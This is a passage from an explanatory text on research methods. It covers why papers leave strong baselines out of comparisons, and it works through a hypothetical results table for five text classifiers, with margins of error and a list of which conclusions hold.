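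Contracts are one reason for omissions. In May 2020, Google compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks, and engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which program had made them. AlphaChip won 13 to 4 against one program and 15 to 1 against the other, and the rest were ties. Goldie and colleagues name neither program, explaining that standard licences prohibit public comparisons. Readers therefore can't check the result.

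More often, researchers leave out a system because it has no code. They tend to choose baselines they can run, so papers with code probably become the usual baselines whether or not their methods are the best. This may help explain why papers with code get about twice as many citations, though Hicsonmez and colleagues stress that the link is only a correlation. Papers from well-known laboratories or on popular topics may also be more likely both to have code and to be cited.

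Reuse is also concentrated on a few projects. Among repositories acknowledged by others, the top 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. If one of these widely used baselines is weak, many papers can report progress by beating it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues warn of this pattern, where each new neural method has to beat only the previous one. Researchers can guard against it by including a well-tuned simple method in the comparison and naming the strongest published systems that are missing from it.

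### A results table for five systems

Suppose the researcher has bought the news archive and wants to compare five systems:

- the researcher's new program
- the news classifier
- an open-weight language model that chooses a topic directly
- a simple classifier that counts words
- a commercial service whose contract forbids customers to publish test results

The researcher draws 2,000 test articles at random. For each system that can be run, the researcher tries 20 settings or prompts and chooses the most accurate, using the same validation articles for every system. Each number has a label showing its source. The table gives percentages with 95% margins, and the margins for one system's lead over another use the method for paired answers described earlier.

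**Block 1. Run by the researcher on the same 2,000 articles**

| System | Source label | Accuracy | New program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | Trained by its author | 91.0 ± 1.3 | |
| News classifier with an open-weight model | Reimplemented, with a substitute model | 88.5 ± 1.4 | 2.5 ± 1.4 |
| Open-weight model, used directly | Rerun | 87.0 ± 1.5 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |
| Word-count classifier | Retrained | 85.0 ± 1.6 | 6.0 ± 1.7 |

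**Block 2. Copied scores, not ranked**

| System | Source label | Accuracy | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News classifier as published | Copied | 92.0 | Different test articles and a closed model |
| Commercial service | Copied from the company | 93.5 | Unknown test articles, and no permission to publish a test |

The margins of error cover only the choice of articles. If scores from five training runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the new program and 0.4 for the rebuilt classifier, including that variation makes the first lead about 2.5 ± 1.7 points, a range still above zero. With 50 tuning tries for the new program and five for the rebuild, roughly half a point of that lead could have come from the extra tuning.

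The researcher has left the commercial service out of the ranking, so the paper should explain what would change if the service really scored 93.5% on these articles.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The new program beats the three other systems in block 1 | Yes |
| It is the most accurate of the four systems that the researcher could test | Yes |
| It is the most accurate of the five systems | No, the service would be 2.5 points ahead |

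The researcher also cannot claim to have beaten the original news classifier, whose published 92% is one point above the new program's score. Even if both test sets were random samples from the same archive, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.4 points, so either system could be better. To compare them directly, the researcher could ask the classifier's authors for their list of test articles and the predicted topics, then run the new program on the same 8,000 articles.
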